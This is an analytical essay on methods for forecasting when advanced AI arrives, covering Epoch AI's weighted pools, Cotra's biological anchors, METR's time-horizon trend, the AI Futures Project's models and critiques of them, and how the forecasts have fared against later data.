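In a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI combined Cotra's anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors with three other models. One linearly extrapolates the rate of major AI discoveries since 1945. Another estimates when scientists could simulate a whole human brain. The third uses Hanson's analysis of historical shifts to faster economic growth.

Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to sum to one, averaged them across the eight people, and used the results as weights in a linear pool.

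| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| AI discoveries | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Shifts in economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Published linear pool | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
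| Linear pool of the figures above | | 6% | 29% | 51% | – |
| Geometric mean of odds of the figures above | | 6% | 24% | 51% | – |

The published pool differs from a direct calculation, probably because Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast and then averaged those curves. The fitted curves need not pass exactly through the figures in the table.

This pool resembles the ministry's problem of combining a structured model with a trend line. The two models that work through the technical requirements, biological anchors and brain emulation, have 53% of the weight and together give a 46% chance by 2050. The three based on base rates and historical trends have 47% of the weight and together give 10%. The pooled figure is 29%, which is not close to either group's estimate.

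Epoch AI justified the linear pool by treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. It pooled five judgement-based forecasts separately, using the geometric mean of odds, because these forecasters had already considered many kinds of evidence. The five were a survey of 738 AI researchers, the Metaculus community, the forecasting team Samotsvety, and the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky. Samotsvety had the largest weight, at 0.40. Pooled, the judgement-based forecasts gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the median of the pooled models.

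Most of that gap comes from the models based on base rates and trends, since Cotra's model alone had a median of 2052. Epoch AI suggested that most of the forecasters were probably relying on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs rather than on base rates.

### Sensitivity to weights and method

Epoch AI warned that the pooled dates for the models depended heavily on the weights, and even more on the pooling method. Its staff gave biological anchors weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83, and pooling the table's figures with each person's weights gives probabilities from 16% to 41% by 2050. For that year, however, the weights matter more than the choice between a linear pool and the geometric mean of odds, which changes the result by only five percentage points.

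The median is more sensitive to the weights. The published pool reaches 54% by 2100 but doesn't reach 90% until 3022, so its curve is nearly flat for centuries. Moving 10 points of weight from biological anchors to semi-informative priors would lower the 2100 figure by about 6 points, to 48%, and push the median into the next century.

Averaging dates instead of probabilities would have an even larger effect. Several of the models' medians are known only to fall after 2100 or after 3000. Using those years as the medians gives a weighted average of 2102, so the true average must be later. The model of AI discoveries has only 3% of the weight but makes the average at least 28 years later. In the linear pool, removing that model changes the probability for 2050 by less than a percentage point. The judgement-based forecasts are much closer together, and the linear pool and the geometric mean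 of odds both give 57% for 2050.

### Objections and replies

The models don't all forecast the same event. Cotra's model forecasts an economic transformation, Davidson's 2021 model forecasts software that can do nearly any cognitive task, and Samotsvety forecast when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Epoch AI acknowledged this and advised readers to treat the pooled dates with extra caution.

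Brain emulation is a harder case because it is one possible route to transformative AI, not a rival estimate of when AI will arrive by any route. If the machine-learning route had a 47% chance of succeeding by 2050 and emulation had an independent 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.53 × 0.75 = 60%.

An average of 47% and 25% cannot exceed 47%. Epoch AI pointed out that the routes are not really independent, since success with one would reduce the incentive to pursue the other. The low weight on emulation also limited the effect on the pool.

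The weights were not based on a track record either. Epoch AI replied that they were only a rough guide to how much its staff trusted each model, and did not necessarily reflect anyone's all-things-considered forecast. Scaling the weights to sum to one also assumes that one of the five models is right. If the staff had reserved 20% for the possibility that none was, the published 27% could have become anything from 22% to 42%, depending on the chance of arrival if all five were wrong. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all her anchors were too low, but nothing for the possibility that they were all too high.

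Several forecasts also share inputs. Cotra's model and one version of Davidson's 2021 model both depend on continued growth in the compute of the largest AI systems. Cotra's personal forecast came from her own model, and Karnofsky also drew on that model. Forecasts with 29% of the weight in the judgement-based pool therefore relied partly on a model that had half the weight in the other pool. Epoch AI kept the two pools separate, but averaging their results, 2089 and 2045, would count her model twice.

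Yudkowsky raised the most basic objection, that biological quantities may be of little use in forecasting AI, in an essay that *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might or Might Not Work* discusses. He argued that AI researchers will not use computation the way evolution or a brain does, so we can't predict when AI will arrive from the amount those processes used. He expected the first successful system to use methods to which Cotra's estimates didn't apply.

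In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the model assumes, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He used the model only to set rough limits on timelines. By 2060, according to Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to find cheaper methods. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

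Karnofsky wrote that on most topics, mild surprise would mean a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. This is an output adjustment with a stated reason and size. He could sympathise with any figure from 25% to 75%. For 2036, his range was 10% to 50%.

This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because an upper limit on the compute required can be useful even if developers find a method that needs less. But the limit holds only if a training run of that size would work, which Yudkowsky also doubted.

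## AI forecasts that put a capability trend inside a structured model

Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much compute a transformative AI would need. Since 2025, forecasters have been able to use more direct evidence, the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They extend that trend to the level they care about, then model how fast developers will reach it.

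### The time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.

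Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, summarise METR's first results. The 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though few systems supported the faster figure. A plain exponential extrapolation is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T),

where H0 is the horizon today and T is the doubling time. The wait until the horizon reaches a required length H* is therefore

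T × log2(H*/H0).

The required horizon length is a judgement. Nikola Jurkovic thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of about 1.5 working months to outdo the best human coders, while Eli Lifland said 10 working years. Lifland's figure is so long partly because he thought METR's tasks and human testers made AI look better than it would on real work. The two requirements are about 10 and 16.3 doublings from a horizon of 15 minutes. The table counts from March 2025.

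| Doubling time | 1.5 months required | 10 years required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | early 2031 | late 2034 |
| 4.5 months | late 2028 | spring 2031 |
| 3.5 months | early 2028 | late 2029 |

The same data and the same simple formula give dates almost seven years apart.

The faster growth in time horizons still appeared after METR revised its tasks and estimates in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, put it at about tenfold a year, against 3.3-fold before 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had also begun rising about twice as fast at around the same time, so the change probably wasn't peculiar to METR's tasks. The post still forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute and can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share.

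The trend is also getting harder to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR has to design much longer tasks to test stronger systems.

### Two models and a separate judgement

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a leading company gets a superhuman coder in March 2027. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its compute. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the date with two models, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the second one.

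The first model, time-horizon extension, modifies METR's trend. Each simulation draws a required horizon and a doubling time from ranges the forecaster chose, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before), and 10% to growth that slows. The model then adds some months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and speeds up progress to account for AI's help with research.

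The second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. At the pace of progress in 2024, the median estimates for the gaps add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch.

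The forecasters also gave an all-things-considered forecast, which allowed for influences outside both models. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast of a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | – | – |
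| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The all-things-considered forecasts are output adjustments. They can't be averages of the models, because each forecast's median is later than the medians of the models behind it. The two models also overlap, since the largest gap in the second one, for both Lifland and Jurkovic, is the time needed for horizons to grow. Their similar dates therefore provide little evidence about whether METR's trend is the right thing to extend.

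Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explains why his group expected slower progress than the other forecasters. They disagreed most about how long it would take to get AI to work without outside feedback. FutureSearch expected 18 months, and the others about 4.5. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, developers can hardly train an AI to do it much faster than that, because they need someone to produce examples or check the results. This disagreement is about one input, which other people can examine. FutureSearch then moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 because governments might intervene, companies might stumble, or companies might not prioritize superhuman coders.

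Some of those reasons, such as possible government action, change the question being forecast, unlike possible errors in the model, because Lifland and Jurkovic had defined their forecast as assuming no government slowdown. The team didn't settle which question to answer until August 2026, when it decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible.

### The dispute over the curve

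In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, near the end of 2028. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the date would be the same even for an AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond. When a reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

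titotal also showed that METR's 11 data points couldn't identify the curve. Two superexponential curves with three parameters each fitted them about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The team replied that METR defines horizons by how long tasks take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which the curve can reach only by growing superexponentially. The team eventually decided that 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth. It also thought that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes.

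That deals with the nanosecond example, but it doesn't support the 10% figure or a curve that steepens from the first doubling. Lifland's intuition was that the steepening would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he wrote down how hard he thought each doubling would be, he found the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons.

Other criticisms led to corrections. The model used a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, rising from about 1.1 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Run backwards, it implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the speed of research without AI, which makes no sense. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to the milestone, the two calculations give

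1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 and √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Fixing this moved the median later by about nine months. After further corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median in Lifland's time-horizon model had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had dropped from about 55% to 30%.

titotal's broader objection was that so few data points can't justify so many parameters. The team answered that it would have adjusted for most of the missing factors by intuition anyway, and that putting them in the model lets others see them. The interpolation error supports the team on this point, because titotal could find it only by reading the code. It also supports titotal, because a simple extrapolation would have had no such multiplier to get wrong.

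### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff.

The model now uses METR's trend to set a requirement instead of a date. The forecaster chooses the horizon an AC would need, and the model converts it into an amount of effective compute, the measure Cotra used. The first doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before. With d at 0.92, the team's median, the tenth doubling takes a little under half as many as the first. If d is 1, steady growth in effective compute makes the horizon grow exponentially.

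The rest of the model calculates when developers will reach that requirement. Training compute follows a projected path, and its growth slows as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment. Algorithms improve through research, which needs people, AI coders and compute for experiments. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up and developers reach the requirement sooner. This speedup is limited because each improvement is harder to find than the last, and because extra coders are of limited use when there isn't enough compute to run their experiments.

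The plain extrapolation can't represent any of this because it makes the horizon depend only on the date. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of chips delays the AC even if nothing else changes.

Most of the change in the forecast came from rebuilding the model rather than from new data. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The team attributes about two of the five years to modeling less help from AI before the milestone, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to counting experiment compute. The last year came from new parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

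The date is still very sensitive to the shape of the trend. Thomas Kwa warns in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing d alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

### Adjusting the December output

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each ran the model with their own inputs and then adjusted the result. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for errors and limitations that nobody had found yet. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, moving the model's median from December 2028 to 2030, and corrections since then had also pushed the date later. His second reason was that the model treats progress on training data as proportional to progress on algorithms, and he thought a shortage of good data might slow progress.

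Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030 and widened the distribution in both directions. His intuition was that the AC was less than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and he thought caution meant later dates.

He also tested a pure exponential curve, which moved his AC forecast five years later, to 2034, with his other parameters fixed. If horizons doubled every four months, as they seemed to have done recently, even the exponential gave 2030. He wasn't sure the other parameters should stay fixed, because someone who believes in exponential growth may also interpret a given horizon differently, and so have a different view of how long a horizon an AC needs. Changing one input at a time can therefore exaggerate the difference between two internally consistent views.

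Two other trends influenced Kokotajlo's judgement without entering the model. One was AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The other was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo thought uplift would be a much better trend to extend than time horizon if someone had measured it regularly.

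### Faster inputs in spring 2026

The team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published its first revision three months later in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter horizon removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

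Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The starting dates are slightly earlier than the ones they gave in December. The shorter doubling times came largely from METR's new data. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because of his impression of one AI system, so that change was a judgement, even though he entered it as a parameter.

### Three anchors in August 2026

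By August the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with using time horizon alone to set the requirement. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an AC, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about the curve. The team kept time horizon as one anchor and added two more, coding uplift and revenue.

The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company will have when it first gets an AC. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about a year's progress. The team expected growth to slow and used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

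The uplift anchor uses the part of the model that calculates how much coding people and AI agents can do together. The forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing. These two inputs and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks varies determine how capable AI must be to do all the coding alone.

The project also describes a simpler version, which extends uplift directly. It assumes that (uplift − 1), the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings:

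4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months to an AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

The choice of milestone matters much less here than it did for time horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x, while a METR study gave 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much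 code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was of the same quality and no wordier. Others at METR disagreed with him.

The evidence for the growth rate is weaker still. It comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this means the gain over 1x doubled about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. The two surveys also may not be comparable, because the first covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

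Readers of the AI Futures Project's post objected to both new anchors, programmer uplift and revenue. One pointed out that making a programmer 20 times faster doesn't show that AI can work without the programmer. Someone replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift shows how far that has gone. Others doubted that revenue tracks capability, because sales can rise through adoption and financing, and competition can hold revenue down while capability rises.

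The model runs each anchor separately and pools the results with weights that each forecaster chooses. This linear pool resembles Cotra's mixture of biological anchors because its anchors differ mainly in how much effective compute they require. All three forecasters gave the uplift anchor the most weight. Kokotajlo gave it 49.9%, and its median was October 2027, according to a reader who quoted his forecast page. That median is earlier than the simple calculation's result, probably in part because the full model lets AI speed up its own progress.

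The August revision also stopped the model from counting AI's help twice. The observed growth in time horizons already includes some help from AI, but the old calibration attributed all of it to human research, and the simulation then added AI's help again. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, with a tenth of that growth due to AI, while the horizon doubles three times. The old method would attribute those three doublings to the other 0.9 orders of magnitude. With AI's help added back, the simulation would produce 3.3 doublings a year instead of 3. The error was small while AI helped little, but it would have grown.

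### How independent the three anchors are

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

He does learn something from the agreement, because his guesses about the horizon, uplift and revenue of an AC could have implied very different amounts of effective compute, and they didn't. But the three dates come from one model with one set of projections for compute and staff, which the team had not updated since December. If each anchor puts the AC 15 months away and effective compute then grows a quarter more slowly than projected, all three dates move to 20 months away and agree as closely as before.

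The inputs also overlap, because Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for both uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo had been forecasting this milestone for over a year, so he knew roughly what dates he expected when he chose the parameters. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

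Nobody has measured the correlation between the three anchors' errors, but it is probably high, so the anchors are worth much less than three independent forecasts. The project could test their agreement better by having a different person set each anchor's parameters without seeing the others' results. Even then, all three anchors would use the same projection of growth in effective compute.

In his final adjustment, Kokotajlo narrowed the pooled distribution slightly and moved it one month earlier, to account for how closely events had followed AI 2027. Lifland again moved his dates later, for the same two reasons as in December. The team's third forecaster thought the model too confident, and lowered its probability of an AC from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Unknown errors in the model are a good reason to widen a forecast, and because the anchors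 share that model, their agreement is a poor reason to narrow one.

### METR's simplified model

Kwa's February 2026 model leaves time horizon out altogether. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He wrote it in about 15 hours, to see whether the larger model's conclusions survived simplification. If f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, his two equations amount to

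S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),
f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v.

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so as f, the share AI can do, rises, each remaining task gets more labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows.

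Kwa assumes that people are always the bottleneck, so the speed-up from automation is 1/(1 − f). Subtracting 1 gives f/(1 − f), the left side of the second equation. His model therefore also implies that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially while effective compute grows at a steady rate, as in Kokotajlo's simple case. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With v at the middle of his range, (uplift − 1) doubles about every nine months. Across the whole range of v, the doubling time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end.

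The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is in 2032. Research and development covers much more than coding, so this doesn't contradict an AC in 2028. Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions, for example that software efficiency doesn't grow superexponentially and that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. Kwa built this caution into the model, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the output.

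Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. In his simulations, a later date required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took its parameters from other timeline models and from asking around. His model shows that the larger model's conclusions don't depend on its detail, but not that automation follows this curve. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

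### Where each kind of evidence entered

The table shows how the forecasters used their evidence at each stage.

| Forecast | Built into the model | Combined | Adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 models, April 2025 | Time-horizon trend, in both models | The answers of FutureSearch's three forecasters | All medians moved later |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizon sets the requirement; compute, labour and AI research set the pace | Nothing by formula | Lifland about 1.5 years later; Kokotajlo one year later and wider |
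| Kwa's model, February 2026 | Growth in compute and software efficiency | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Uplift and revenue can also set the requirement | Three anchors, with each forecaster's weights | Kokotajlo one month earlier and narrower; Lifland later; third forecaster less confident |

In December, Kokotajlo accounted for revenue and coding uplift through private judgement. In August, they became weighted anchors, so other people can now see and change their weights. A forecaster who now adjusts the model's output for strong revenue growth would count that growth twice.

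The team has never pooled its members' forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo work closely together and use the same model, but their dates remain well apart. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland attributed the gap to several parameters and to different intuitions about how soon progress in coding agents will lead to an AC. One reader found it odd that they hadn't persuaded each other, while another thought the disagreement was informative. Publishing the forecasts separately keeps the disagreement visible, but anyone who needs a single date has to decide how to weight them.

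## How the AI forecasts have fared

The main milestones in these forecasts, such as transformative AI and the full automation of AI research, had not happened by December 2026, so nobody can score the predicted dates yet. But people can check some inputs, such as the growth of effective compute, and compare predicted capabilities with measured ones.

### Growth in effective compute

Cotra's biological anchors model and Davidson's 2023 model both assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data show it grew 10.7-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports this comparison, which comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model.

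Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. They ignored the trend towards longer training runs and underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, instead of the expected 1.3. Their estimate of total growth was too low by a factor of 3, which is the product of a 2.3-fold error on algorithms and a 1.3-fold error on physical compute.

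A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, closing that gap takes this many years:

11.5 / log10(annual growth).

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as expected | 21 | 2041 |
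| 4.6-fold, with Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 17 | 2037 |
| 8.3-fold, with the actual rate for algorithms | 12 | 2032 |
| 10.7-fold, with every input corrected | 11 | 2031 |

Cotra's published median of 2052 was later than the date in the first row partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. The second row uses the rate from Hernandez and Brown's study, about 1.7-fold a year, without her downward adjustment. The adjustment made the forecast worse, but the study's own rate was already much too slow. According to the retrospective, algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, than on easy ones like the study's image-recognition test.

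Crox found a similar shift in Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved that date to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed far less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. This second update alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs became more expensive, and settled on about 2030. The retrospective mentions only the growth figures, but about half of the correction came from Crox's estimate of what AI could already automate, which he admitted was hard to support with data.

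Another of Cotra's inputs looks doubtful. She estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader quoted in *Open Thread 422* points out that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms changed enormously over that time.

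### A wider mixture or a better input

Adding more anchors would not have corrected the growth error, because every anchor used the same growth rate. The retrospective reports that the dates barely change if Cotra keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. It leaves open whether the mixture worked as intended or the high and low anchors cancelled out by luck. With 3.6-fold growth, the forecast date would be 2031 only if the requirement were about 10^29 FLOP, close to the lifetime anchor, which had 5% of the weight. A forecaster who trusted that anchor could have reached an early date, but the growth rate would still have been wrong.

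Combining Cotra's model with others would probably have made things worse. Epoch AI's 2023 pool moved the median to 2089.

A mixture over growth rates would have been more useful. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. If she had given equal weight to algorithms improving 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold a year, the rough calculation would have given 2041, 2037 and 2032. The early date would have had a third of the probability, which is a useful warning, but the median would still have been 2037. Only a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have moved the median to the early 2030s.

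One commenter on the retrospective doubted even that. He suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed another parameter to keep her forecast date respectable. The retrospective's writer replied that Cotra had almost no other studies to choose from, so she had little freedom to pick a convenient number. The commenter pointed out that she later shortened her forecast through several other changes, which shows that she could adjust other parameters too.

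The growth rates are observed outcomes, but the retrospective's figure of "twenty years too late" comes from comparing Cotra's date with later forecasts. If progress stalls before full automation, 2052 could still prove more accurate than 2031.

### METR's seven-month doubling

METR's first estimate, that time horizons double every seven months, was too slow for the year that followed. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to a chart reproduced in *The Real World vs the Graphs* by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026). That is four doublings in a little over a year, or one every three to four months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of just under an hour.

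Later evidence supports the faster pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, and Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The uncertainty range for the old figure was 129 to 211 days, so the two estimates are compatible, but a forecaster extending the trend for several years would get quite different dates from them.

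The newest systems are the hardest to measure, because they fail few of METR's tasks. The 50% point then lies beyond most of the data, so one or two results on long tasks can move it a long way. METR's Joel Becker said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that staff were increasingly nervous about their published figures, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an extremely wide range. Longer tasks would help, but METR finds them difficult to make. METR and Epoch AI built a set called MirrorCode, but AI systems could do much of it before it was finished.

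### The grade for AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario, by comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. A quantity that took 16 months to progress as far as the scenario predicted for 12 months would score 75%. In August 2026 the project estimated that overall progress was at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which quantities it included and how it averaged them.

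The project used this grade as another forecasting method. It calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo put the date at early 2028 for 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after publication:

20 / 0.75 ≈ 27 months and 20 / 0.60 ≈ 33 months.

The full range of grades, 70% to 90%, would give dates from February to late summer 2027.

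Some of the scenario's predictions did much worse than the average. Public concern about AI had not risen in the survey the project had chosen, although the project thought that survey was a poor measure. The scenario predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI companies together in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Coding uplift scored low partly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. The August grade left out older predictions about benchmarks and compute and, for lack of data, the computing power of China's leading company.

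So the grade is a rough summary of a few quantities, at least one of which the project estimated. It is also weak evidence about whether the relative pace will stay constant. The scenario speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, so real progress could fall far behind if AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumes.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Three months later, new evidence suggested that the feedback was already strong. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times.

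The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

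Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other models.

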